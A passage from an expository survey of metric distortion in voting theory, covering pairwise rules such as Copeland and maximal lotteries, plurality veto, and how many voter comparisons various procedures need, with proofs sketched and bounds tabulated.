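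The obvious objection to these guarantees is that people's preferences need not behave like distances. The detour in the proof of the bound of 5 assumes that if two voters are both close to candidate Y and one of them is also close to X, then the other can't be far from X.

Real voters might violate this assumption. Two people may both be happy with Y, while X pleases the first and horrifies the second because of a single issue such as abortion. If each of the three good matches is a distance of 1 and the bad one is 10, the second voter is 10 from X directly but only 3 by way of Y and the first voter. We cannot tell from ballots whether such voters are common, because every set of rankings fits some set of distances.

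Supporters of the model point to a long tradition in political science of treating voters and candidates as points in a space of issues. Anshelevich and colleagues give the examples of an axis from liberal to conservative and another from libertarian to authoritarian. On this view, two people who disagree sharply about abortion are far apart on that issue, and no candidate can be close to both. This is plausible if voters care about the same issues to a similar degree, but less convincing if one voter ignores an issue that decides another's vote. The triangle inequality holds without that assumption when the candidates are sites for a hospital and a voter's dissatisfaction with a site is measured by travel distance.

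Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, point out that plurality and Borda reach 2m − 1 even on a line. Copeland does better on a line than in general. If the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every rival, so Copeland elects that candidate, with a factor of at most 3.

The shape of the space matters more for single transferable vote, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first choices until one is left. Skowron and Elkind prove that its distortion in general spaces is at least of order √(ln m) and at most of order ln m. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the distortion is bounded by a constant on a line and grows no faster than ln ln m in any fixed number of dimensions.

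If the triangle inequality holds only approximately, so that the direct distance may be up to ρ times the length of a detour, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below ρ² + ρ + 1. Plurality matching, which achieved the optimal factor of 3 for exact distances in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020), guarantees a distortion of at most 2ρ² + ρ. If costs are squared distances in ordinary space, ρ is 2, and these bounds are 7 and 10.

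Copeland keeps a bound independent of m in this setting too. The argument for one majority gives a factor of at most 2ρ² + 1, and applying it twice squares that factor. For ρ = 2 the result is 81, which is crude but holds for any number of candidates. Bounded violations of the triangle inequality therefore weaken the guarantee without making it depend on m, while unbounded violations, like the 51 indifferent voters above, remove it.

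A ratio of costs can also make an outcome look much better than a ratio of utilities does for the same voters. In the earlier four-candidate election, each voter had utility 0.999 for their favourite, 0.001 for W and 0 for the others, and A had 333 times W's welfare. If each voter's cost is 1 minus their utility, the costs satisfy the triangle inequality, so the same voters fit the metric model. W's total cost is then 0.999n and A's is about 0.667n, which makes W only 1.5 times as costly. Copeland's bound of 5 therefore allows some outcomes that are an almost total loss of welfare in the utility model.

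## How good a rule can be that sees only pairwise totals (2017 to 2026)

Copeland's distortion comes close to its worst case, 5, in an election where nearly everyone prefers the best candidate to the winner. One might expect rules that also use the size of each win to do better, perhaps even to reach 3, the lowest distortion any deterministic rule can guarantee.

### A counterexample with five candidates

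*Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* used an election with only three kinds of voter to refute the conjecture that Ranked Pairs has distortion 3. Here is that election with 100 voters.

| Voters | Ranking | Distance to A | to B | to C | to D | to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | D, E, B, C, A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 33 | E, C, D, A, B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 34 | A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

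A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, each with 67 votes. In the other six pairs, the candidate later in the alphabet wins with 66 votes. Ranked Pairs keeps the four results with 67 votes and rejects the others, because each would complete a cycle, so it elects A, although 66 voters prefer E to A. The voters' total distance is 365 to A and 101 to E, which makes A's total 3.6 times E's.

In the paper's example, the results that Ranked Pairs keeps and those it rejects differ by a single vote. As the paper extends the example to longer chains of candidates, the distortion approaches 5. The paper conjectures that no pairwise rule can have distortion below 5, which would have meant that knowing the win rates does not help in the worst case.

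### A lower limit of 3, even for lotteries

The same paper proved that no pairwise rule can guarantee a factor below 3, even if it chooses the winner by lottery. As in the utility model, the proof uses an election where every win rate is 50%. Half the voters rank candidate X first and the other half rank X last, and the other candidates appear in every possible order equally often. X can be a candidate that the rule elects with probability at most 1/m.

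Let the voters who rank X first stand at X, at distance 2 from every rival, and let the others be at distance 1 from all candidates. The total distance is n/2 to X and 3n/2 to each rival. With ten candidates, the lottery's expected factor is at least 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. With m candidates, it is at least 3 − 2/m, which approaches 3 as m grows.

The rankings contain information that would help here. Half the voters rank X first, so random dictator elects X with probability 1/2 and its expected factor is only 2. The other half rank X last, which gives X a win rate of 50%. Each rival has a similar win rate but appears at places throughout the rankings. This difference is lost in the weighted tournament, which contains only the pairwise totals.

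### The weighted uncovered set

Munagala and Wang disproved the conjecture about 5 in 2019 by adding win rates to the uncovered set. They choose a threshold λ between 1/2 and 1. A candidate W belongs to the weighted uncovered set if, for every rival B, at least one of these conditions holds:

- W's win rate against B is at least 1 − λ.
- There is a candidate Y such that W's win rate against Y is at least 1 − λ and Y's win rate against B is at least λ.

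With λ = 1/2, this is the ordinary uncovered set. A larger λ lets W lose to B by a wider margin but requires Y to beat B by more.

The set is never empty. If it were, each candidate would fail both conditions against some rival, and following these failures would eventually lead to a cycle X₁, X₂, …, Xₖ in which each candidate fails against the next and Xₖ fails against X₁. X₁'s win rate would be below 1 − λ against X₂ and above λ against Xₖ, so the list would contain consecutive candidates P and Q such that X₁'s win rate is at most λ against P and above λ against Q. P's win rate against X₁ would then be at least 1 − λ, so P would meet the second condition against Q, which contradicts the assumption that P fails against Q.

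Let D be the distance from W to B and E the distance from Y to B. If W meets the first condition, the inequality for a single comparison bounds the distortion by 2/(1 − λ) − 1, which equals 1 + 2λ/(1 − λ).

Now suppose W meets the second condition. If E is at least D, each of the λn or more voters who prefer Y to B is at least D/2 from B. Electing W instead of B adds at most D to anyone's distance, so the factor is at most 1 + 2/λ. If E is smaller than D, the proof has a few more steps:

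- A voter who prefers Y to B is at least E/2 from B.
- A voter who prefers W to Y is at least (D − E)/2 from B. Otherwise the voter would be so close to B that Y would be closer than W.
- A voter with both preferences also prefers W to B, and so is at least D/2 from B, the sum of the two limits.
- B's cost is therefore at least (1 − λ)n(D − E)/2 + λnE/2.
- Electing W instead of B adds at most E to the distance of each voter who prefers W to Y, and at most D to everyone else's. The total increase is at most λn(D − E) + nE.

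The ratio of the terms containing D − E is 2λ/(1 − λ), and the ratio of those containing E is 2/λ. The increase is therefore at most B's cost times the larger ratio. The table shows how the resulting factors change with λ.

| λ | 1 + 2λ/(1 − λ) | 1 + 2/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 3.44 | 4.64 |
| 0.618 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 0.7 | 5.67 | 3.86 |

The guarantee is the larger of the two numbers in each row, so the best λ makes them equal. This happens when λ² = 1 − λ, which gives λ = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, and both numbers are then 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236. Munagala and Wang show that no other threshold gives a better guarantee for rules of this type.

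The improvement applies only to the total distance. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* also proves that Copeland stays within a factor of 5 on the sum of the k largest distances, for every k at once. Munagala and Wang's rule does not improve on that bound.

### Why maximal lotteries reaches 3

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues closed the gap for randomized rules by proving that maximal lotteries has distortion 3, the lowest any pairwise rule can achieve.

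In the cycle where Copeland does badly, W beats Y and Y beats B by 51 to 50, while B beats W by 100 to 1. The maximal lottery elects W and B with probability 1/101 each and Y with probability 99/101. Y is a mediocre choice, but the lottery's expected total distance is about 2.9 times B's, compared with about 4.8 times for W.

The proof for all elections uses a split of the candidates. Pick any distance t, and call a candidate near if it is within t of the best candidate B and far if it is not. The triangle inequality gives two facts:

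- If a voter is more than t farther from the winner than from B, then the winner is far and the voter prefers every near candidate to it. A winner who was closer to the voter than some near candidate could be at most t farther away than B.
- If a voter prefers some far candidate to B, then twice the voter's distance to B is more than t.

So it is enough to show that, for every t, a random voter is at least as likely to prefer some far candidate to B as to prefer every near candidate to a far winner. Adding up these inequalities over all t shows that the expected extra distance is at most twice the average distance to B, which gives a factor of 3.

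Let P be the probability that the lottery draws a far candidate, and assume 0 < P < 1, since the other cases are easier. A randomly chosen voter is as likely to prefer a near draw to a far draw as the reverse. If near draws did better, the lottery restricted to near candidates would beat the full lottery, which no distribution can do. So the probability that the winner is far and the voter prefers every near candidate to it is at most P/2.

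Next, let f be the probability that a random voter prefers a far draw to B. Anyone who prefers a near draw to B must either prefer that near draw to the far draw or prefer the far draw to B. The probability of preferring a near draw to B is thus at most 1/2 + f. Since B cannot beat the lottery, a draw from the lottery must win at least half of the comparisons with B:

Pf + (1 − P)(1/2 + f) ≥ 1/2

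This simplifies to f ≥ P/2. At least a fraction P/2 of voters therefore prefer some far candidate to B, which completes the proof.

### When only the winner of each pair is known

A lottery also helps if the rule uses only the unweighted tournament. In *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, Frank and Lederer prove that the best possible distortion for such randomized rules is 4, compared with 5 for deterministic ones. Their rule computes a maximal lottery as if every majority win were unanimous.

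As in Kempe's result, a winner connected to B by k majority wins has a factor of at most 2k + 1. Every candidate this lottery can draw is at most two wins from any other candidate. The lottery also has to do at least as well as B in majority votes, so the probability that it draws a candidate who needs two wins to reach B is at most one half. The expected number of wins is therefore at most 1.5, so the expected factor is at most 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.

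The lower bound uses an odd number of candidates arranged in a circle, where each beats the half of the others that follow it. A lottery does best by choosing every candidate with equal probability, which gives a distortion of 4 − 3/m for m candidates, or 3 with three candidates and about 3.67 with nine.

In simulations, the difference between using win rates and using only majority results nearly disappears. Frank and Lederer generated elections with 5 to 15 candidates from 14 distributions and computed the highest factor that any distances consistent with the ballots could produce. The average was usually between 2 and 2.5, and the two kinds of maximal lottery performed almost identically. They found a similar pattern in Spotify song rankings from 2017, with countries as the voters, where random dictator often did much worse than both lotteries. The guarantees of 3 and 4 therefore describe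 unusual ballots, and the computed factors already assume the worst distances, however unlikely those are.

### A longer path with no added loss

Lotteries are unsuitable for many decisions, so it matters how low the distortion of a deterministic pairwise rule can be. Charikar, Tan and colleagues lowered the upper bound on that distortion from 4.236 to 3.9312 in 2025, using the unblanketed set. In 2026, Lin and Wang used the path-unblanketed set to lower it to 1 + 2√2 ≈ 3.8284.

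Both rules can be understood through the same split into near and far candidates. Write w(a, b) for the win rate of a against b. Suppose the rule elects W, and pick a t for which W is far. The fraction of voters who prefer every near candidate to W is at most w(a, W) for any near candidate a. The fraction who prefer some far candidate to B is at least w(b, B) for any far candidate b. W's factor is therefore at most 1 + 2λ if every split has a near candidate a and a far candidate b with

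w(a, W) ≤ λ × w(b, B).

Here λ is at least 1 and is no longer a threshold for win rates. Lin and Wang draw an arrow from b to a whenever this inequality holds. In every split, W is far and B is near, so if a path of arrows leads from W to B, at least one arrow on it goes from a far candidate to a near one. That arrow gives the inequality we need.

Different splits can use different arrows, but each split needs only one, so the bound contains a single factor of λ however long the path is. Every arrow in Lin and Wang's paths compares a win rate against W with one against B. In a chain of majority wins, however, each win compares a new pair of candidates and adds 2 to the bound.

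For example, suppose W gets 30% against B and 60% against Y, and Y gets 55% against B. With λ = √2, there is no direct arrow from W to B, because B's 70% against W is more than √2 × 30% ≈ 42%. But there is an arrow from W to Y, since Y gets only 40% against W, and another from Y to B, since B's 70% against W is less than √2 × 55% ≈ 78%. W's cost is therefore at most 3.83 times B's. These win rates do not meet the conditions for the weighted uncovered set with λ = 0.618, because W's 30% against B is too low for a direct comparison and Y's 55% against B is too low for a two-step one.

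If no path leads to B, a path may end at a proxy K instead. Its arrows then use win rates against K rather than B, and K must satisfy w(B, W) ≤ λ × w(K, B). This condition covers every t smaller than the distance from K to B. For any larger t, K is within distance t of B, so a comparison with K can replace one with B.

The unblanketed set also uses proxies, but allows at most one other candidate between W and the proxy. Lin and Wang remove this limit, which lets them lower λ to √2. They prove that every election has a candidate who passes the test against all rivals. If none did, the failures would form a cycle, and the missing arrows would imply impossible win rates, such as two candidates' shares against each other adding up to more than 100%.

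The bound of 3.8284 is exact for this rule, but the worst case needs only two candidates. If they split the vote 58.5 to 41.5, both pass the test, and a fixed tie-break may elect the less popular one. This worst case is easy to avoid, so it does not prove that every pairwise rule must have distortion this high. For elections with five or six candidates, Lin and Wang prove with computer assistance that a smaller λ works, which lowers the factor to 3.3346. With at most four candidates, Ranked Pairs achieves 3.

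### Seventeen electorates with the same win rates

Deterministic pairwise rules cannot guarantee a distortion of 3 in general. Charikar, Tan and colleagues found a lower bound of 3.1128 with five candidates, and Lin and Wang raised it to 3.1828 with 17.

Such examples are hard to find because the most obvious ones are too symmetric. Munagala and Wang proved that if the candidates can be arranged in a circle so that the weighted tournament looks the same from every position, every candidate is within a factor of 3 of the best. Charikar, Tan and colleagues therefore used a cycle in which the win rates increase from one step to the next.

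Lin and Wang prove their lower bound by constructing 17 electorates, one for each of 17 candidates. In each electorate, the corresponding candidate's total distance from the voters is at least 3.1828 times the best candidate's. The win rates in all 136 pairs are the same in every electorate, so a deterministic pairwise rule must elect the same candidate in all 17, including the electorate constructed for that candidate. Its distortion is therefore at least 3.1828. A rule that uses full rankings can elect different candidates in different electorates, and the plurality veto winner's total distance is at most 3 times the best candidate's in each.

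The best factor for deterministic pairwise rules therefore lies between 3.1828 and 3.8284. Discarding the rankings raises the best guaranteed factor by between 6% and 28%.

### What triples and full rankings add

Charikar, Tan and colleagues also asked how much a rule could gain from aggregate rankings of groups of more than two candidates. For groups of three, these are the fractions of voters with each of the six possible orders. They give a lottery based on these fractions with distortion slightly below 3, which no pairwise rule can achieve. For deterministic rules, they prove that the distortion approaches 3 as the groups get larger, even if voters name only their favourite and least favourite in each group.

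*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* lowers the bound for triples to 7/3 and proves that this is optimal. It uses a stable 2-lottery, which is based on a variant of the game that defines maximal lotteries. One player draws two candidates from a lottery, the other names a challenger, and a random voter picks their favourite of the three. In a stable lottery, no challenger wins more than a third of the time, with ties between copies of the same candidate broken at random.

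This is enough to identify X in the earlier election, where every win rate was 50%. In any triple that includes X, half the voters favour X and a quarter favour each of the other two. The stable 2-lottery elects X with probability 1/2 and splits the remaining probability equally among the other candidates, so its expected factor is 2. Pairwise rules cannot guarantee better than 3 − 2/m with the same voters.

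With full rankings, a deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of 3, and a randomized rule can go lower. In 2024, Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reached 2.753 by mixing maximal lotteries with a rule that elects a random voter's favourite from the weighted uncovered set. The mixture works because maximal lotteries has distortion close to 3 only when nearly half the voters are clustered around the best candidate, and the other rule does well in those elections.

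The upper bound on distortion fell quickly in 2026. Shah credits Frank and Ye with independently reaching 2.5 by mixing maximal lotteries equally with a randomized version of plurality veto. Shah then lowered the bound to 2.1441 with a stable lottery in which the number of draws is random. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* reached 2.1248 by replacing the number of draws with a more general function, and showed that its family of rules cannot get below 2.1232. The best lower bound for any randomized rule is 2.1126.

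The newest results are preprints that rely unusually heavily on AI and computer checks. Shah obtained his proofs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and verified them himself. The main ideas behind the bound of 2.1248 came from the same model and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Lin and Wang also used OpenAI's tools to design and program their computer-assisted proofs. All three papers verify their key inequalities by computer, but their bounds are less settled than the older ones.

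With a lottery, win rates have no advantage over first choices in this model, because random dictator, which uses only first choices, also has distortion 3. But a deterministic rule can guarantee distortion of at most 3.8284 using win rates, while no deterministic rule that uses only first choices has a bound independent of m.

The table gives the best possible distortion for each kind of information about the rankings, or the best known lower and upper bounds where the exact value is unknown. Win rates can be calculated from triples, so the deterministic upper bound for triples is the one for win rates. All the upper bounds hold for any number of candidates.

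| Information used | Deterministic rules | Randomized rules |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of each pair | 5 | 4 |
| Win rates | 3.1828 to 3.8284 | 3 |
| Aggregate rankings of triples | 3 to 3.8284 | 7/3 ≈ 2.333 |
| Full rankings | 3 | 2.1126 to 2.1248 |

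## What to ask voters and how many questions it takes (2017 to 2026)

In the metric model, random dictator has distortion 3 even though it uses only one voter's first choice. Plurality veto also achieves 3, without a lottery, using first choices and vetoes. Neither rule uses a tournament. So if voters report their preferences exactly, the case for pairwise comparisons depends on how easy they are to collect and how many a rule needs.

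### Why one random favourite is enough

Suppose random dictator picks voter v, whose favourite is F. Any voter u can reach F by going first to the best candidate B, then to v, and then to F:

d(u, F) ≤ d(u, B) + d(v, B) + d(v, F)

Since v is at least as close to F as to B, the right-hand side is at most d(u, B) + 2d(v, B). The rule picks v at random, so the expected value of d(v, B) is the voters' average distance to B. The winner's expected total distance is therefore at most 3 times B's.

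Random dictator nearly reaches this limit in the election where plurality had a factor of 199. Only one of the 100 voters names W, so the rule's expected factor is (199 + 99 × 1)/100 = 2.98.

The 1% chance of a factor of 199 remains. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos point out in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) that a guarantee that holds only on average is sometimes not enough.

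*Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* describes a slightly better lottery that uses the same information. It needs only the number of first choices for each candidate and has distortion 3 − 2/m. No lottery based only on these numbers has a better guarantee.

### How plurality veto removes the lottery

Plurality veto reaches the same bound by pairing each voter with a particular voter instead of a random one. Suppose W wins. Whenever a voter v removes a vote from some candidate X, W still has at least one vote. Voters remove a vote from the remaining candidate they like least, so v likes W at least as much as X. The removed vote came from a voter u whose favourite is X. Pair v with u, and pair the last voter with whoever cast the last remaining vote. The same detour as before then gives

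d(v, W) ≤ d(v, X) ≤ d(v, B) + d(u, B) + d(u, X) ≤ d(v, B) + 2d(u, B).

Each voter casts one vote and removes one, so each appears once as v and once as u. Summing over all voters shows that W's total distance is at most 3 times B's. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) bases a faster version of the rule on this pairing.

Munagala and Wang knew in 2019 that a candidate with a similar pairing would guarantee a factor of 3, but they could not prove that every election has such a candidate. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* proved it with a lemma about matching voters to candidates. Plurality veto later made the pairing easy to find, because it forms as voters take turns.

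The vetoes also solve plurality's problem with identical candidates. In the ten-candidate election where plurality can elect W with a factor of 19, each candidate has ten first-choice votes, but 90 of the 100 voters like W least. W loses all its votes once ten of those 90 voters have cast their vetoes.

### Favourites alone are not enough without a lottery

A deterministic rule that uses only voters' first choices cannot have distortion independent of m. When all candidates have equally many first choices, whichever candidate the rule elects may be in the same position as W in plurality's worst case. The rule's distortion is therefore at least 2m − 1, so no such rule does better than plurality in this model.

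Longer lists reduce worst-case distortion only roughly in proportion to their length. Suppose each voter ranks their k favourites among m candidates, where m is a multiple of k, and the candidates fall into m/k groups of k, each listed by an equal share of voters. If the rule elects W, the voters who listed W's group may be halfway between W and a point where all the other voters and candidates are. These voters make up k/m of the total, so the distortion is 2m/k − 1. With 100 candidates and lists of ten, no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 19.

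The best upper bound is a few times higher. Anagnostides and colleagues credit Kempe with a rule whose distortion is at most 79m/k, and with a technique from another of his papers that lowers this bound to 12m/k. They lower it to 6m/k + 1, or 61 in this example, by showing that there are always chains of two pairwise wins with large enough margins, where Kempe's proof used chains of three. They also conjecture that a pairing like plurality veto's exists for a fraction k/m of the voters, which would lower the bound to 4m/k − 1.

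Other short messages have the same problem as the list. Kempe proved in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2020) that if each voter sends one message of b bits about m candidates, and all voters use the same code, any deterministic rule has distortion of at least order m/b. Naming one of 100 candidates takes 7 bits, and a full ranking takes 525. Plurality veto needs only two names from each voter, but it avoids this limit because each veto depends on earlier vetoes.

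### The price of a full tournament

Estimating a tournament takes far more answers than collecting a list of favourites, even if each question goes to a randomly drawn voter. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples, bounds the number needed. If N random voters compare two candidates, the sample win rate differs from the true win rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²).

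There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The probability of an error larger than ε in at least one of them is at most the sum of the probabilities for all pairs, which is m(m − 1)e^(−2Nε²). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(m(m − 1)/δ) / (2ε²).

The table uses an error of at most 0.05 on every pair with 95% confidence, so ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

| Candidates | Pairs | Answers per pair | Answers in total |
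|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,500 | 67,500 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 2,440 | 12 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 3,360 | 1.7 billion |

The number of voters does not appear in the formula, so a country needs no larger a sample than a city. The number of answers needed per pair grows slowly with m, but the number of pairs grows as m², so the total becomes impractical. Copeland's distortion is 5 in all three rows, which shows that a rule can have bounded distortion and still need an unbounded number of answers as m grows.

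Asking fewer voters more questions each reduces the total number of questions. The calculation does not require different voters for different pairs, so the same 2,440 voters could compare every pair of the 100 candidates. If a voter's preferences are consistent, a standard sorting method finds their full ranking with at most m log₂ m comparisons, or 664 here, instead of 4,950. This lowers the total from 12 million to 1.6 million.

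Anagnostides and colleagues analyse how many voters to sample when each gives a full ranking of the m candidates. A sample of order log(m)/ε² voters is enough to stay within ε of Copeland's factor of 5 with 99% probability. For the rule from *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, order m/ε² voters are enough to stay within ε of its factor of 3. A close election does not require a larger sample, because the sample winner's total distance to all voters satisfies the bound even if a different candidate would win among all voters.

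### What sampling errors do to the guarantee

Small errors in the estimated win rates have a limited effect on the distortion bound. If an estimated win rate is 0.5 and the error is at most 0.05, the true win rate α is at least 0.45. The bound for one pairwise comparison, 2/α − 1, then rises from 3 to about 3.44.

The Copeland winner may be connected to the best candidate only through a chain of two pairwise wins. If each win has at least a fraction α of the vote, where α is at most 1/2, Kempe's bound on the distortion is 2/α + 1. An error of 0.05 lowers α from 1/2 to 0.45 and raises the bound from 5 to 5.44. Allowing an error of 0.1 would raise the bound to 6 but require only a quarter as many answers, about 17,000 for ten candidates.

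### A knockout with m − 1 pairs

A rule can also use fewer questions by skipping most of the pairs. In each round of a knockout, as in many sports competitions, the remaining candidates meet in arbitrary pairs, and a majority vote eliminates one from each pair. Finding a winner takes only m − 1 majority votes.

A knockout with 100 candidates has seven rounds. If the best candidate, B, loses, whoever beat B either wins the knockout or loses in a later round. A chain of at most seven majority wins therefore leads from the winner to B. A chain of k wins gives a factor of at most 2k + 1, so the bound is 15. With m candidates, the bound grows in proportion to log m, and Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the knockout's actual distortion does too.

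If random voters decide each pair, the same accuracy as before takes about 1,660 answers per pair, or 164,000 for all 99 pairs, instead of 12 million. Sampling errors raise the bound of 15 slightly, as they do for Copeland.

If voters compare fewer than m − 1 pairs of the m candidates, distortion is unbounded, because the candidates split into at least two groups with no comparisons between them. If all voters are located at a candidate in one group, the rule could still elect a distant candidate from another, since no answers compare the two groups.

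### A limited number of questions for each voter

In many settings, the main limit is how many questions each participant is willing to answer. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha (2024), in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of Polis, an online platform where people submit comments on a public issue and vote on other people's comments. No one can judge every comment, and someone who leaves the site may never return.

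If each voter answers at most t comparisons between two candidates, no deterministic procedure can guarantee distortion below m/t − 1, where m is the number of candidates. The n voters answer at most tn questions in total, so some candidate A appears in at most 2tn/m of them. If the procedure elects A, the voters it did not ask about A may all be far from A and close to every other candidate. If it elects someone else, those same voters may all be located exactly where A is. With 100 candidates and ten questions per voter, the distortion is at least 9 in one of these two cases.

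In the sampling calculation, Copeland's factor can stay close to 5 with one question per voter because the questions are assigned at random. The lower bound allows the voters asked about A to have entirely different views of A from the rest, which random assignment makes very unlikely in a large electorate. With 12 million voters and 100 candidates, one question each is enough for a factor of 5.44 with 95% confidence, but the deterministic guarantee at t = 1 cannot be below 99.

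Ebadian and colleagues also give a procedure that comes within a constant factor of their lower bound and visits each voter only once. It relies on a shorter version of plurality veto:

- The first half of the voters name their favourites, which takes m − 1 comparisons each.
- The others, one fewer if n is even, take turns removing a vote from the remaining candidate they like least, which takes at most m − 1 comparisons each.
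- One vote remains at the end, and the candidate who holds it wins.

This halves the original rule's 2m − 2 questions per voter but raises the distortion bound from 3 to 5. The proof of the new bound uses the distance D between the winner W and the best candidate B. Each voter v who removes a vote from a candidate X can be paired with the voter u who cast it. Since v likes W at least as much as X, and u likes X at least as much as B, the triangle inequality gives D ≤ 2d(v, B) + 2d(u, B). Each pair's total distance to B is therefore at least D/2. There are about n/2 pairs, so B's cost is at least about nD/4. Electing W instead of B adds at most D to each voter's distance, or nD in total, which is at most about 4 times B's cost.

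If each voter answers only t questions, where t is less than m − 1, the procedure holds a series of small elections. In each one, a new group of voters uses the shorter plurality veto to choose among t + 1 of the remaining candidates, and the losers are eliminated. Finding an overall winner takes R = (m − 1)/t elections, rounded up, and the distortion is at most 6R + 1. With 100 candidates and ten questions per voter, the bound is 61.

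### When questions cannot depend on earlier answers

This procedure chooses its questions based on earlier answers from the same voter and from others. That may be impossible if everyone answers at the same time, or undesirable if earlier voters' preferences should not affect which questions later voters get. Ebadian and colleagues determine how much worse a procedure must do under such restrictions when t is small compared with m.

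| A question may depend on earlier answers from | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|
| anyone | order m/t |
| other voters only | between order m/t and order m/t + log m |
| the same voter only | between order m²/t² and order m²(log t)²/t² |
| nobody | order m²/t |

With 100 candidates and ten questions, m/t is 10, m²/t² is 100 and m²/t is 1,000. Other voters' answers help so much because they let the procedure drop losing candidates early. Without them, it has to spread its questions over all pairs. A voter's own answers help because sorting a few candidates settles many pairs at once. For example, sorting ten candidates takes at most 33 comparisons and settles 45 pairs.

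Ebadian and colleagues leave open how many questions per voter, t, are enough for a constant bound on distortion when each voter receives all their questions at once, chosen using other voters' answers. Their lower bound stops growing with m once t is of order m, but their upper bound is still of order log m there. A constant bound is certain only when t is of order m², which is enough to ask each voter about every pair.

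They also mention that distortion is unbounded under any design when the candidates are all possible statements in a language, because most of them will never appear in any question. Bounding it requires further assumptions about the candidates or more powerful questions.

### An approval vote after a poll

Voters can also answer in two rounds instead of one at a time. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (Frank and Peters, 2026) uses approval voting, in which voters may support any number of candidates and the candidate with the most approvals wins. One weakness is that voters must decide how far down their ranking to approve. Simple rules such as approving one's top three candidates have unbounded distortion, so the cut-off must depend on what other voters prefer.

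In this protocol, every voter first names their favourite in a poll, and the results are published. Each voter then approves candidates from the top of their own ranking down until they have approved the favourites of at least a fraction k of all voters.

In the first example, 40 voters rank A, B, C, 35 rank C, B, A, and 25 rank B, C, A. With k = 1/2, each voter's approved candidates must have at least 50 first choices between them. A's supporters approve A and B, who have 65 first choices. The other 60 voters approve B and C, who have 60 first choices. B wins with 100 approvals, against 60 for C and 40 for A.

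The distortion is at most the larger of (2 − k)/k and (3 − k)/(1 − k). The first grows as k shrinks, because a candidate can then win with few approvals. The second grows with k, because voters then approve candidates they like much less than their favourite. The two are equal at k ≈ 0.382, where the bound is 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236. At k = 1/2 the bound is 5. The paper proves that these bounds are exact and that no other way of using the poll to choose approvals can guarantee a distortion below 4.236, if the rule treats all voters alike.

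The proof again pairs voters who are connected through a third candidate. If a voter approves W, the candidates ranked above W are the favourites of less than a fraction k of voters, so that voter considers W at least as good as the favourites of more than a fraction 1 − k. The winner also has at least kn approvals, which provides enough of these connections to bound its total distance from the voters.

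Each voter needs to make only order m comparisons, because finding the cut-off does not require sorting the whole ranking. This does not settle the open question above, since the comparisons used to find the cut-off depend on the voter's earlier answers. The poll can also use a random sample, which weakens the guarantee slightly.

The same proof covers an even simpler rule, the majoritarian compromise. Voters reveal their first choices, then their second choices and so on, until at least half of them have named the same candidate. Frank and Peters lower the bound on its distortion from 11 to 5. The 2m/k − 1 limit for lists of a fixed length k does not apply, because the lists here grow as needed.

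### Plurality veto in a few rounds

The original plurality veto asks few questions, but the voters have to wait for one another. With a million voters, the last veto comes after 999,999 others. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of rounds to any chosen r ≥ 2 by organizing the vetoes as a tree:

- Every voter names their favourite, and voters with the same favourite form a group.
- The groups merge in stages, several at a time. At each merger, the candidates are the winners of the groups that merge, and all the voters in these groups rank only those candidates.
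- A computer runs plurality veto on the rankings to find the merged group's winner. All mergers at one stage happen in the same round.
- The winner of the last merger wins the election.

With 100 different favourites and three rounds, groups merge ten at a time. Each voter names a favourite in the first round and ranks at most ten candidates in each of the next two.

The distortion is at most 2r − 1, which is 5 for three rounds. The groups start with a factor of 1, because each group's winner is the favourite of everyone in it. Each stage adds at most 2, because comparing the new winner with the winners of the merging groups in the pairing argument adds at most twice B's cost. With two rounds the distortion is 3, but voters may have to rank nearly all the candidates. With eight rounds, groups merge two at a time and the bound is 15, the same as in a knockout with 100 candidates.

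The next table compares the procedures for 100 candidates. The figures are based on the assumption that voters find a favourite or least favourite candidate by making one comparison at a time, and sort candidates by the method mentioned above.

| Procedure | Comparisons per voter | How voters take part | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 99, from one voter | one answers | 3 on average |
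| Copeland with full rankings | 664 | all at once | 5 |
| Plurality veto | 198 | favourites, then vetoes in turn | 3 |
| Shorter plurality veto | 99 | one visit each, vetoes in turn | 5 |
| Small elections with t = 10 | 10 | one visit each, in turn | 61 |
| Approval after a poll | order m | two rounds | 4.236 |
| Tree plurality veto | 165 | three rounds | 5 |

Copeland is the only procedure in the table that needs a full tournament, and several others do better with fewer questions. If voters can reliably name their favourite among 100 candidates, pairwise majorities have little advantage in this model. They are more useful when voters can compare only two candidates at a time or make mistakes, since all these guarantees assume exact answers.

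### Asking how strong a preference is

Another option is to collect some of the information that rankings omit. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies ballots on which voters rank the candidates and mark any place where they strongly prefer one candidate to the next. For example, a vegetarian and a meat eater may both rank pizza above steak, but only the vegetarian would mark the preference as strong. A strong preference could mean that the next candidate is at least twice as far from the voter as the preferred one, though the paper allows any ratio.

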